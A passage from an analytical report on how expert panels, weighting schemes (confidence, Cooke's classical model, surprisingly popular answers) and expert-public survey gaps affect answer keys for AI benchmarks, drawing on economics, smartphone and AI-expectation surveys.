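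The panel's agreement may also reflect which 41 economists were on it. Bet On It's *An Amazing Consensus among Economists* argues that a hand-picked group cannot represent the profession. It cites a wider survey of economics professors in which only 49.3 percent opposed raising the minimum wage, and Democratic and Republican voters often gave quite different answers. This objection doesn't discredit the panel as a source of well-informed opinion, but it counts against describing the panel's votes as what economists in general think.

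These studies show that economists' politics and opinions are correlated, but not whether politics changes how economists judge an argument. Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, tested this with an experiment. Between October 2017 and April 2018, they asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries to rate the same 15 statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Some saw each statement attributed at random to either a mainstream author, usually the real one, or a less mainstream author. Others saw no names. One pair of authors was the economist Richard Thaler and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, and another was Friedrich Hayek and Sigmund Freud.

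Participants agreed 7.3 percent less on average, or 0.22 standard deviations, when a statement was attributed to the less mainstream name. If the average answer lay between "neutral" and "agree", that is roughly a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. The drop appeared for 12 of the 15 statements. When no name was given, agreement was 11.3 percent lower than with the mainstream name, and it was lower for all 15 statements. Yet 82 percent of the participants said that a statement should be judged by its content alone.

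Together, the two drops mean that economists agreed more with a statement attributed to an outsider than with the same statement without a named source. Much of the effect may therefore be deference to any named scholar, and ideology may explain less of it than the paper's title suggests. The comparison is imperfect because Javdani and Chang told the group shown no names that the sources had been left out so that people would judge the content, which may have made that group stricter.

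In *Who Said or What Said?*, the working paper behind the article, Javdani and Chang (2019) tested and rejected the defence that the economists were reasonably using the source as a clue to what a statement meant. Many of the statements were broad and open to interpretation, and an author's other work can help a reader understand them. But specialists on a topic should need that help less, and changing the source affected specialists and non-specialists alike. It also left the economists' stated confidence unchanged, and its effect differed substantially with their own politics, which is the hardest result to explain as careful reading. A benchmark can easily avoid the problem by leaving out the names. The Chicago panel's statements usually have no author to react to, but some are introduced with the name of the politician who proposed the policy, such as the New York governor's tax on second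 homes.

### From the definition of an expert to the last round

Studies of economists have used different criteria to decide whom to invite. Gordon and Dahl's economists were professors at seven departments. Javdani and Chang counted anyone with a graduate degree in economics, and gathered addresses from the websites of universities, government agencies and think tanks. Howard and Sylvan wanted economists with expertise on climate change, so they searched 45 leading journals in economics, environmental economics and development economics. They listed everyone with a doctorate in economics who had published an article there since 1994 that discussed climate change and had implications for the debate about it, even if climate was not its main subject.

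Anyone can check and repeat this rule, which is a considerable advantage. But it counts an economist with a single relevant article from 1996 as an expert and excludes a government economist who has spent twenty years on flood defences and published only official reports. It also excludes climate scientists and philosophers who work on duties to future generations. Howard and Sylvan concede that highly ranked journals might not publish the whole range of opinion. They added the development journals partly to reach more authors from outside rich countries.

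They invited 2,169 economists in February 2021. Of the 738 who took part, 74 percent said that "immediate and drastic action is necessary" on climate change, up from 50 percent in their 2015 survey. Some of the rise could come from the change of sample, because the 2021 pool was larger and also drew on another field's journals. Most of it is probably real, since nearly 80 percent of the 2021 respondents said they had become more concerned over the previous five years.

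The people who ignore an invitation create a separate problem. Suppose an organiser invites 100 experts, 20 respond, and 80 percent of those agree with a statement. That is 16 people. If all 80 of the others disagree, agreement among everyone invited is 16 percent. If all 80 agree, it is 96 percent. In general:

lowest possible agreement = response rate × agreement among respondents

highest possible agreement = lowest possible agreement + (1 − response rate)

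Only 34 percent of the climate economists responded, so the share of all those invited who wanted drastic action could be anywhere from about 25 to 91 percent. Without some assumption about the 1,431 who did not take part, the survey can't establish that even a majority wanted it. A weak assumption is enough, though. If 38 percent of the non-respondents held that view, about half the share among respondents, then so did a majority of those invited. Howard and Sylvan also looked for signs of non-response bias in the answers to their questions about the size of climate damage, which fewer people answered. Response rates were similar across types of respondent, and people who answered after a reminder gave much the same estimates as those who answered at once. Late respondents are only a rough substitute for people who never respond, but the extremes of 25 and 91 percent look very unlikely.

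A larger sample doesn't narrow these limits. If Howard and Sylvan had invited ten times as many economists and received the same proportion of answers, the range would still be 25 to 91 percent. The formula also covers only the people invited, so it cannot correct for a bad definition of "expert".

Non-response matters less for Javdani and Chang's main result, even though they estimate that only around 15 percent of those invited took part. They randomly assigned names to statements among participants, so the groups they compared differed only by chance. Economists who answer long surveys may still be unusually sensitive to names. Of the 3,288 people who began, 454 quit during the background questions and another 409 after starting on the statements. Javdani and Chang's ethics approval barred them from using incomplete answers, and their tests found no sign that this had biased the results.

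### The smartphone statement

The panel for the consensus statement on smartphones and adolescent mental health by Capraro and colleagues, released in May 2025, went through all these stages of selection. The team sent its first survey to 229 people, posted it on forums for social psychologists, decision researchers and experimental economists, and asked early respondents for more names. It invited 288 people over four surveys. About 110 answered a typical question in the first survey and about 122 in the last. They came from 11 disciplines, and slightly over half worked in the United States.

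The procedure was a form of the Delphi method. In the first survey, the experts also described the evidence they knew of for each claim. Valerio Capraro, who had done no earlier research on the subject, condensed their comments into draft statements for the panel to rate. A review team checked his drafts. He revised the statements in response to criticism after each round except the last. Rating stopped at unanimity or after three rounds.

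Capraro and colleagues' figures for five of the claims show what this did to the level of agreement:

| Original claim | Thought it probably true at first | Final statement, shortened | Rated it accurate or somewhat accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adolescent mental health has declined in the USA | 91.0% | There is evidence of a decline | 99.2% |
| Adolescent mental health has declined in the Nordic countries | 40.5% | There is some evidence of a decline in some of these countries | 97.9% |
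| Heavy use can cause sleep deprivation | 82.3% | It can cause some sleep problems; how far it causes deprivation is unclear | 97.6% |
| Heavy use can fragment attention | 72.5% | The evidence is not robust enough to confirm a causal link | 97.4% |
| Heavy use can cause behavioural addiction | 72.5% | There is preliminary correlational evidence and almost no experimental evidence | 92.2% |

In the first survey, belief in the 26 claims ranged from about 41 to 97 percent. By the end, every statement had between 92 and 100 percent support. The statements had been rewritten as descriptions of the evidence, with qualifications that people on both sides could accept, so the final percentages overstate how much the experts agreed about phones. After Babel, Jonathan Haidt's newsletter, complained that aiming for unanimity had made the wording more hedged than the experts' own beliefs. That is fair,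 though readers who want to know what researchers have demonstrated may prefer the hedged version.

Another reason the first survey would make a poor answer key is that more experts chose "probably true" than "probably false" for all 26 claims. If a builder scored AI systems by the side that more experts took, a system that answered "probably true" to every claim would get full marks. Capraro and colleagues acknowledge that they studied possible harms but not benefits, and that starting from Haidt's book excluded other sets of claims.

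The dispute over the statement has mostly concerned who took part. Jay Van Bavel, one of the project's leaders, announced it as an expert survey like those on climate change. Muffett reported in *NYU psychology professor taken to task for hawking dubious paper about children* that critics on social media accused him of selecting arbitrary experts. Howard and Sylvan could at least answer such a charge by pointing to their list of journals, whereas Capraro and colleagues had no fixed definition of an expert.

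A commenter on After Babel questioned the panel's knowledge, noting that many experts had reported rigorous field studies that the later review could not find. The published figures give this some support. Of the 94 people who described the evidence on behavioural addiction, 11 reported wide-scale causal evidence from multiple field studies or similar sources, whereas the final statement called experimental evidence "virtually absent". But the review had also missed a randomised experiment from 2022, which two critical comments pointed out in the last round.

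Several of the best-known sceptics are not among the paper's authors, including Christopher Ferguson, Candice Odgers, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski. Fortune names three of the four among Haidt's critics. Capraro and colleagues say they invited all of them personally, and that some may have responded anonymously. Four people could not have changed the totals much. If all four had called the claim about phone-free schools probably false, the share answering "probably true" would have dropped from 70 to 67 percent. Their absence matters more if other sceptics stayed away for the same reasons, and the responses don't show whether any did. It probably matters least for the final statements, many of which include the sceptics' own point that good causal evidence is lacking.

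Anonymous respondents seem to have been more critical than named ones. In the first survey, 70 of 92 named respondents thought that heavy use can cause behavioural addiction, compared with 9 of 17 anonymous ones. The lowest average ratings in the later rounds also came from anonymous respondents. Sceptics may have preferred to stay anonymous, or being named may have made people more agreeable, but the groups are too small to tell.

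Critics were also more likely to leave. The nine experts who dropped out after the second survey had given the drafts an average of 3.55 out of 5, compared with 4.42 among those who stayed. Capraro and colleagues reply that they answered the critics' comments and invited several critics onto the review team, so the objections influenced the text even when the people who raised them had left. This is a good defence of the wording but a weaker one of the percentages. If all nine had stayed and rejected the final statement on phone-free schools, its support would have fallen from 93.6 to 86 percent, and its grade from A to B on the project's consensus scale. The 102 people who accepted that statement were about 35 percent of the 288 invited.

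A different definition of an expert would have produced a different panel. In June 2026 the Kids Play Tech Lab at McGill University published *Panic First, Evidence Later*, which presents the arguments of six "world leading domain experts" on Haidt's book. All six, including Ferguson, Odgers, Orben and Przybylski, are critics of the book. A builder who recruited them would probably get strong agreement on most of the 26 claims, with far fewer answers of "probably true".

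## Confidence weighting and tests of experts against known answers

Even with a fixed panel, the result depends on how much each vote counts. The Chicago panel of economists publishes two graphs for each question. One counts every economist equally. The other uses confidence weighting, which counts each answer in proportion to the confidence the economist reported. The idea is sensible, since someone who has studied a policy for years probably knows more about it than a colleague reasoning from general principles. But it improves the result only if confident experts are right more often, and checking that requires questions with known answers.

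### Counting answers by confidence

The calculation is simple:

confidence-weighted share = total confidence of those who agree / total confidence of everyone who answers

If six economists agree with a statement at confidence 4 and four disagree at confidence 9, the unweighted share in agreement is 60 percent, but the weighted share is 24 / (24 + 36), or 40 percent. Weighting reverses a 60 percent majority if the dissenters are on average more than 1.5 times as confident as the majority, and a 75 percent majority if they are more than three times as confident.

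Ratios above 1.5 do occur between people who give different kinds of answer. In *Male and female voices in economics*, Sievertsen and Smith (2022) studied 104 economists on the Chicago panel and its European counterpart. Those who answered "uncertain" reported an average confidence of 4.6, compared with 8.0 for those who strongly agreed or disagreed. Their figures imply about 5.7 for plain agreement or disagreement. At these averages, the Federal Reserve statement on which 41 percent were uncertain and 37 percent disagreed would give "uncertain" 41 × 4.6, or 189 points, and "disagree" 37 × 5.7, or 211. A benchmark builder using the weighted result would therefore record "disagree", while the unweighted vote gives "uncertain". Weighting counts against "uncertain" in this way on every question, including those where it is the best response to the evidence.

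The panel's two graphs also differ because the unweighted one includes members who did not answer and the weighted one drops them, as the Clark Center Forum's *Methodology* explains. If 24 of 50 economists agree, 16 disagree and 10 don't answer, and everyone who answers reports the same confidence, agreement is 48 percent on the unweighted graph and 60 percent on the weighted one. The difference comes entirely from dropping the members who did not answer, but a reader could easily attribute it to confidence.

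### Confidence and accuracy

*Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) is mainly an audit of AI models, but it also contains the largest study of the panel's confidence. Gürdal and Torul took 37,738 answers from human experts, each with a stated confidence, and checked how often they matched the modal answer, the one the most panelists chose. The match rate rose with confidence up to a moderate level and then fell. The economists' average confidence was equivalent to 57.8 percent, and they matched the modal answer 52.4 percent of the time. Gürdal and Torul call the pattern "contrarian confidence" and suggest that the most confident panelists tend to hold minority positions.

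Those panelists may have been right. Suppose 25 economists agree with a statement about tariffs at confidence 6, while three who have worked with the customs data disagree at confidence 10. Gürdal and Torul's method would record 25 moderately confident successes and three very confident failures, even if the customs data proved the three right. Gürdal and Torul acknowledge this limit and note that a modal answer may have only 40 percent of the votes.

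Some of the confident economists counted as misses may not disagree with their colleagues. Gürdal and Torul required an exact match on a five-point scale, so an economist who strongly agrees when most colleagues merely agree counts as a miss. Sievertsen and Smith found that strong answers come with high confidence, so the exact-match rule alone could produce much of the fall at the top of the curve. In an earlier analysis of 7,024 votes from the same panel, pstblog (2016) also found that confidence rose with distance from the median answer, but 25 votes accounted for most of the relationship.

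Confidence also varies with things other than knowledge. Sarsons and Xu (2021), in *Confidence Men?*, found that women among top American economists were less likely than men to give a judgment, less likely to agree or disagree strongly, and less confident in their answers. Marginal Revolution's *The gender confidence gap in economics* (2021) quotes gaps of 7.3 percentage points in the likelihood of choosing an extreme answer and 0.221 points in confidence on the ten-point scale. Sarsons and Xu attribute the gap to questions outside the economists' own fields. If they are right, weighting may partly be working as intended, because people should be less sure about subjects they don't study. But men's confidence drops by less when they answer questions outside their fields.

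Sievertsen and Smith dispute the explanation. In their data, the gap in confidence between men and women was largest among specialists answering questions of core theory. They ask the panel's organisers to reconsider weighting, because women's share of the opinions falls from 19 percent to 18 percent after weighting by confidence. The loss is small, and women's average confidence in the raw data was slightly higher than men's, at 6.01 against 5.99. Women were less confident, by 0.46 points, only when compared with men who had similar careers and answered the same question. So weighting is unfair to a woman relative to a comparable man, but it hardly changes the panel's overall results.

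Who is on the panel matters more. When Sievertsen and Smith recalculated the answers as if 80 percent of the panelists were women, "uncertain" was the most common answer to 75 of the 396 questions, up from 47. Only three questions moved between agreement and disagreement. Nobody knows which version is closer to the truth, because neither study had correct answers to compare with the votes.

### Cooke's classical model

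In the late 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that weights experts by how well they do on a test, which he calls the classical model. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes how it works.

The organiser asks each expert about the quantities the panel was convened to estimate, which existing data can't settle. The organiser also asks calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the experts don't know but the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert gives a median, a low figure and a high figure. The expert should think the true value is equally likely to be above or below the median, with a 5 percent chance of being below the low figure and a 5 percent chance of being above the high one.

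The calibration answers produce two scores, statistical accuracy and informativeness. Statistical accuracy measures how plausible the expert's probabilities are, given the true values. With ten questions, about one true value should fall outside the expert's 90 percent ranges. A perfectly calibrated expert would have two or more misses about 26 percent of the time, but seven or more only about nine times in a million. The score is a probability of this kind that also accounts for how often the true values fall above or below the expert's median estimates. Informativeness is higher when the expert's ranges are narrow compared with the spread of everyone's answers.

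weight = statistical accuracy × informativeness, or zero if statistical accuracy is below a cutoff

The organiser then rescales the weights to add up to one. Suppose researcher A scores 0.5 for accuracy and 0.6 for informativeness, which multiply to 0.30, and researcher B scores 0.3 and 1.5, which multiply to 0.45. A gets 40 percent of the weight and B gets 60 percent. Researcher C gives very narrow ranges and scores 2.5 for informativeness, but most of the true values fall outside those ranges. C's accuracy is therefore 0.0001, which is below the cutoff, so C gets no weight. The software chooses the cutoff that gives the combined panel the best score. Under confidence weighting, C would probably have had the most influence of the three.

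Finally, the organiser averages the experts' probability distributions using these weights. Averaging their best guesses instead can produce large errors. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes a case in which 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The true number was 200. A few very high guesses pulled the average of the experts' medians up to 533, but the medians of the combined distributions were close to 200. Cooke (2026) argues in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* that such extreme guesses are common enough that adding experts makes an average of best guesses worse.

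### How well performance weighting works

Most experts do poorly on the calibration questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, report that only 133 of 516 experts gave probabilities that a standard statistical test would not reject at the 5 percent level. The experts served on professional panels on subjects from volcanoes to childhood obesity. Reputation doesn't seem to help an organiser find the good ones, since Cooke writes in *Resources* that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status.

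To test whether the differences between experts were luck, Cooke and colleagues took 49 panels and shuffled the answers to each question among each panel's members 1,000 times. If good scores were luck, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49, the experts' average accuracy was higher than in 95 percent of the shuffled versions, whereas chance would produce two or three such panels. So some experts are consistently better than others, at least within one set of questions.

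To see whether the weights help with new questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated them from 80 percent of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. They averaged the results over every possible split, of which a panel with ten questions has 45. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 42 of 49 panels. Its statistical accuracy was slightly worse, averaging 0.43 compared with 0.54, but its narrower ranges more than made up for this in the combined score. An organiser who cares more about avoiding overconfidence than about precision might reasonably keep equal weights.

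Cooke and colleagues also compared errors in single-number predictions. The usual method, an average of the experts' medians, typically had 1.65 times the error of the performance-weighted combination. The performance-weighted combination therefore reduces error by about 39 percent, not the 65 percent they report. Combining the experts' distributions with equal weights achieves most of that reduction. The usual method's error was 1.46 times that of the equally weighted combination, so performance weighting reduces the remaining error by only about 12 percent. For someone building an answer key, asking experts for ranges instead of votes may therefore help more than identifying the best experts.

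Cooke wrote or co-wrote all these evaluations of his own method, and earlier checks by other researchers were less favourable. Robert Clemen found that performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 panels, which could easily be chance, and one of two studies by Lin and Cheng found no significant difference. Both checks left out one question at a time. Colson and Cooke object that this favours equal weights, because removing a question shifts weight towards the experts who did badly on it, and their coin-tossing example shows that the bias is real. But even under Cooke's own procedure, performance weights did worse than equal weights on a panel about the effectiveness of surgical procedures, however many questions Colson and Cooke used to set them.

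A builder could apply the model to part of the school board's question. Before the national studies of phone pouches came out in 2026, someone with access to the results could have asked researchers for ranges for the first-year changes in suspensions and test scores. The researchers' scores on these questions could then have set their weights for forecasts of effects nobody had measured yet, such as pupils' well-being five years later. A panelist who had called the harms of a ban minimal and given a narrow range around zero for suspensions would have lost influence.

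### The surprisingly popular answer

The classical model needs calibration questions. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a method that needs only the question being asked. Each person answers it and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The organiser then picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if few people chose it.

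The standard example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. According to *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021), real crowds often answer yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. With invented numbers, say that 65 of 100 people answer yes and 35 answer no. Those who answer yes have no reason to expect much disagreement, and predict on average that 87 percent will say yes. Those who answer no know that Philadelphia is famous and that many people will guess wrong, so they predict 72 percent. The average prediction is

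0.65 × 87 + 0.35 × 72 = about 82 percent

Only 65 percent said "yes," fewer than people predicted, while 35 percent said "no," compared with a predicted 18 percent. The method therefore selects "no," which is correct.

Confidence weighting would not have produced the right answer here. If those who said yes were 75 percent sure and those who said no were 78 percent sure, the weighted share for yes would still be 64 percent. People who are wrong about Philadelphia have little idea that they are missing something, so their confidence is a poor sign of their error. Their predictions of other people's answers are a better sign, because they don't foresee how many people will disagree.

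*Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) sets out the method for two possible states of the world. Suppose everyone thinks that 95 percent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 65 percent would if it were not. Nobody is completely sure which is the case, so each person predicts a share somewhere between the two figures. The actual share will be 95 percent, above every prediction, if Philadelphia is the capital, and 65 percent, below every prediction, if it is not. Comparing the vote with the average prediction therefore reveals the truth, even though a majority says yes in both cases.

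According to Nature Asia, Prelec and colleagues asked groups of 20 to 50 people questions on subjects including state capitals, general knowledge and art prices. They also asked dermatologists to make diagnoses. MIT reports that their method made 21.3 percent fewer errors than majority voting and 24.2 percent fewer than confidence weighting. These percentages don't show that confidence weighting did worse than majority voting, because the team did not collect confidence ratings in every experiment. The improvement is substantial, but the method still got many questions wrong.

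It also depends on some members of the group knowing the answer and realising that others don't. If every researcher on a panel has relied on the same misleading review, nobody will expect the others to be wrong, and the wrong answer can still win. The basic version also assumes that people answer honestly and aren't trying to influence the outcome. An advocate of phone bans could help "yes" by voting for it and predicting that hardly anyone else would. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* proposes a variant for voters who have an interest in the result.

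Prelec and colleagues suggest using the method for disputes about artistic merit as well as factual ones. But like Condorcet's theorem, it needs a correct answer that does not depend on the vote. If a panel votes on whether freedom from supervision is part of a good childhood, and "yes" gets more votes than the panelists predicted, the result may show only that they underestimated how many of their colleagues hold that view.

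### Predicting experiments and social trends

Experiments offer a direct test of expertise, because researchers can record experts' forecasts before anyone sees the results. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academic experts to predict how hard people would work at a dull online task, alternately pressing two keys for ten minutes. The experts made predictions for 15 incentives, which ranged from small payments to psychological encouragement. Their average forecast came close to the results and was more accurate than 96 percent of the individual experts. Citations, academic rank and field did not predict accuracy, which fits Cooke's claim about status. Confidence predicted accuracy to some extent, and unlike Gürdal and Torul, DellaVigna and Pope could compare confidence with real outcomes.

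Experts predicted the amount of effort under each incentive better than students and online workers did, but they were no better at ranking the incentives correctly. A school board choosing between a pouch policy and a ban during lessons mainly needs to know how the options rank.

Experts have done worse at predicting the results of large trials that test many programmes at once. For *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021), Katherine Milkman and colleagues randomly assigned 61,293 members of an American gym chain to a comparison group or one of 54 four-week programmes meant to increase exercise. About 45 percent of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits. Outside forecasters, including professors of public health, failed to predict which would work best. In a later trial with almost 690,000 pharmacy patients, Milkman's team tested 22 text-message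 reminders about flu vaccination. The messages raised vaccination by 2 percentage points on average, and neither experts nor laypeople picked out the most effective one. The options within each trial were fairly similar, which makes ranking them harder than telling a paid task from an unpaid one, but policymakers often have to choose between similar options too.

In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023), the Forecasting Collaborative tested social scientists' predictions about society as a whole. After receiving past data, 86 teams made monthly forecasts for a year on subjects such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. Six months later, 120 teams took part in a second round. On average, their forecasts were no more accurate than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that the past average would continue, or than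 the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they had expertise in the particular subject and used simple models. The contest began in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, which made the year unusually difficult to forecast, but the simple rules were tested on the same period. Life satisfaction is also one of the main things that a panel on human interest would need to predict.

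*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, collected predictions about the American economy from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. They forecast economic growth, employment and inequality in 2030 and 2050, and the effects of six policies. The economists' typical growth forecast was about 2.5 percent a year, while most official and private forecasts were nearer 2 percent. Nobody can score the predictions yet, but later researchers can use the official forecasts as a baseline, and the results for 2030 should show whether economists, AI experts or experienced forecasters deserve the most weight.

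### Questions that nobody can score

The forecasts of policy effects in that survey will be much harder to check. The economists predicted that if AI progressed rapidly, a retraining programme would raise the share of Americans in the labour force by one percentage point in 2030. They gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance and the programme a 10 percent chance of being adopted. If the two were unrelated, there would be only about a 1.4 percent chance of both happening. Even then, somebody would have to estimate how many people would have been in the labour force without the programme. Milkman's team could use a comparison group for this kind of estimate, but a national policy usually has none.

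Calibration questions avoid this problem only if skill at answerable questions carries over to unanswerable ones. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, point out that organisers consult experts where other data don't exist, which makes accuracy difficult to measure. The shuffling test gives some evidence that skill carries over, since the same experts did well across different questions within a panel. It can't show that experts who predict next year's suspensions well can also predict how a phone ban will affect pupils' lives at 40.

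Trade-offs have no known answers against which to calibrate experts. Sievertsen and Smith classed 40 percent of the economists' questions as normative, meaning that they require a value judgment. One question was whether it was a good idea, considering both efficiency and the distribution of gains and losses, to let video companies pay more to internet providers. As with the phone ban, future data could reveal the gains and losses but not how to weigh them.

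Performance weights could do harm if an organiser applied them to the whole question. A researcher who predicted the rise in suspensions almost exactly would get a large weight. If the panel then voted on whether the ban was in pupils' interest, that researcher's opinion of how bad a suspension is would also count for more, although the test measured only skill at predicting the number of suspensions. An organiser can avoid this by weighting only the forecasts and collecting views on the trade-off separately.

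## Surveys comparing experts, the public and the people affected

An organiser who separates forecasts from views on a trade-off still has to decide whose views to collect. The choice matters because many questions show a large expert-public gap, meaning that experts and the general public answer the same question differently. People who live with an illness or disability also rate life with that condition differently than doctors do, and differently than members of the public who try to imagine it.

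A gap between expert and public answers doesn't show which group is right. Experts may know more, or they may be protecting their own interests. The two groups may also read the question differently, trust institutions to different degrees, or want different things. A benchmark builder can use the experts' answers and ignore the public's if experts simply know more. But if the groups want different things, a benchmark based on expert answers would penalize an AI system for sharing the public's values.

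### Gaps on economic policy

In the summer of 1996, interviewers telephoned 1,510 randomly chosen Americans and 250 economists for the Survey of Americans and Economists on the Economy. The survey team drew the economists at random from members of the American Economic Association who had doctorates, worked full-time as economists and specialised in domestic policy. This random sample is more representative of such economists than the hand-picked Chicago panel. *What Makes People Think like Economists?* (Caplan, 2001) analysed 37 questions that both groups answered.

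Eighteen of the questions asked whether a possible problem was a major cause of the economy's shortcomings, a minor cause or no cause. With these answers scored 2, 1 and 0, the public averaged 1.23 on "There are too many immigrants", while economists averaged 0.22. Other questions asked whether something was good or bad for the economy, or whether family incomes had kept up with the cost of living. Economists were generally more positive about the past and the future, but the two groups almost agreed that inadequate education and training were holding the economy back.

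For *Economic Experts versus Average Americans*, Sapienza and Zingales (2013) removed the jargon from 19 of the Chicago panel's statements and put them to the public between December 2011 and December 2012. Each survey wave covered about 1,000 American households. On average, the share who agreed with a statement differed by 35 percentage points between economists and the public. The gap ranged from 5 points, on school vouchers, to 70, on whether a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars.

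Two of the statements were directly about human interest. About 95 percent of the economists agreed that Americans had on average been better off with NAFTA, the trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, than they would have been under the earlier rules, compared with 46 percent of the public. Fifty-one percent of economists and 56 percent of the public agreed that most students would be better off if the government spent its education money on vouchers.

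The economists and the public differed more on vouchers than the 5-point gap in agreement suggests. Of the economists, 43 percent were uncertain or had no opinion and 6 percent disagreed, compared with 9 percent and 35 percent of the public. A builder who compared only the shares in agreement would miss the main difference, which is that far more of the public had taken a side.

### Gaps on AI

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports the Pew Research Center's 2024 surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. Pew recruits its public panel by randomly sampling home addresses and weights the answers to match the population. It found the experts by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences and asking them to confirm that they worked on AI and lived in the United States. There is no census of AI experts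 to weight against, so the expert figures describe only those who replied.

Of the experts, 56 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Experts were also more likely to expect a positive effect on how people do their jobs (73 percent, compared with 23 percent of the public). The public was more likely to expect fewer jobs overall (64 percent, compared with 39 percent of experts), but experts were more likely to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62 percent, compared with 33 percent of the public).

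Who counted as an expert affected these results. Among the experts, 63 percent of men and 36 percent of women expected a positive effect on the country. Given the overall figure of 56 percent, these shares imply that about three-quarters of the experts surveyed were men. If half had been women, and each sex had answered in the same way, the overall figure would have been about 50 percent. That is still almost three times the public's figure, so the sex ratio explains only a little of the gap between the experts and the public.

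*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared American adults with staff at Anthropic, the AI company that published the study. In August 2026, 39 percent of the adults and 91 percent of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but 5 percent of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then.

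A Korean-language summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), describes the samples. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted the sample to match the population. Anthropic itself polled 1,334 employees from every department, without weighting. The public could answer "don't know", and 12 to 21 percent did, depending on the question, but the published percentages exclude those answers. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. Counting the "don't know" answers would lower the public's 39 percent to between 31 and 34 percent. When Morning Consult repeated the question in September with 7,613 adults, the published figure had risen from 39 to 44 percent, so the gap between experts and the public on a fast-moving subject can evidently shift by several points in a month.

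### Self-interest and ideology

Economists in the 1996 survey were richer than the public and felt more secure in their jobs, and 95 percent of them were men. Someone with a safe, well-paid job might well find it easy to approve of companies cutting staff. Caplan's *Sociotropes, Systematic Bias, and Political Failure* tests whether such differences explain the gap between economists' answers and the public's, using a statistical model that estimates how each characteristic moves a person's answer up or down the scale. The model includes income, job security, recent and expected income growth, political party, ideology, education, age, race, sex and whether the person is an economist. If being an economist still predicts someone's answers when the other characteristics are held fixed, those characteristics can't fully explain the gap.

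The marker was statistically significant for 31 of the 37 questions. Caplan also calculated how a typical member of the public would answer if they were an economist but otherwise the same. The gaps below are on the scale from 0 to 2.

| Possible problem with the economy | Public's average | Economists' average | Gap | Gap after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign aid spending is too high | 1.53 | 0.14 | 1.39 | 1.12 |
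| Companies are sending jobs overseas | 1.59 | 0.48 | 1.11 | 0.80 |
| Business profits are too high | 1.27 | 0.18 | 1.09 | 0.93 |
| There are too many immigrants | 1.23 | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0.70 |
| Too many people are on welfare | 1.61 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| Taxes are too high | 1.50 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.30 |

Personal characteristics account for more than half of the gap between economists and the public on welfare and taxes, but only about a fifth of the gap on foreign aid. Income itself contributed little. In the 2001 analysis, it had a significant effect on only four of the questions where being an economist also mattered, and richer people were further from the economists' view on three of these. However, job security and rising income moved people towards economists' opinions, so self-interest has some effect on how people see the economy.

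Ideology doesn't explain the gaps between economists and the public any better. Conservatives were closer to economists on nine questions and liberals on seven. Economists worried less than very conservative Republicans about high profits and executive pay, and less than very liberal Democrats about immigration and foreign aid. *Systematically Biased Beliefs About Economics* (Caplan, 2002), another analysis of the same survey, rejected the idea that economists' self-serving bias alone explains the gaps. It found that adjusting for ideology and party, if anything, widened them slightly.

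These adjustments cover only what the interviewers asked about. All 250 economists had the highest level of education on the survey's scale, so the marker compares them with other highly educated people and extends the result to everyone else. It also can't separate what people learn in an economics degree from whatever led them to choose one. People who already trusted markets at 18 may have been more likely to enrol.

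Self-interest is harder to rule out in surveys about AI. The pay and careers of Anthropic's staff depend on the success of the technology they were asked about, and their employer designed the comparison. They also build and use advanced AI every day, which is the study's stated reason for surveying them. Their interests and their knowledge could each be expected to raise their forecasts, so comparing their forecasts with the public's can't separate the two effects.

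Sacher and colleagues report that in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Staff therefore seem to share the public's view of how automation affects jobs, but they expect much more automation. If they were trying to make AI look harmless, they would have had a reason to deny the link. However, a company can also benefit from a reputation for building something powerful, and forecasts of upheaval don't harm that reputation.

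Comparing experts with one another can help, because they share much of the same training. McClain and colleagues found that 60 percent of AI experts at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at companies. Employment may have shaped those opinions, but people who distrust companies are also less likely to work for one, and employees may know of precautions that outsiders can't see. Surveying the same researchers before and after they change jobs would help separate these explanations.

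On some questions, experts and the public may only appear to disagree. Asked whether AI would benefit or harm them personally, 76 percent of experts in the Pew survey chose benefit, compared with 24 percent of the public. Both groups could be right, because an AI researcher and a cashier have different prospects. Anyone who used the experts' answer as ground truth for people in general would be generalising from those with the most to gain.

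### Knowledge

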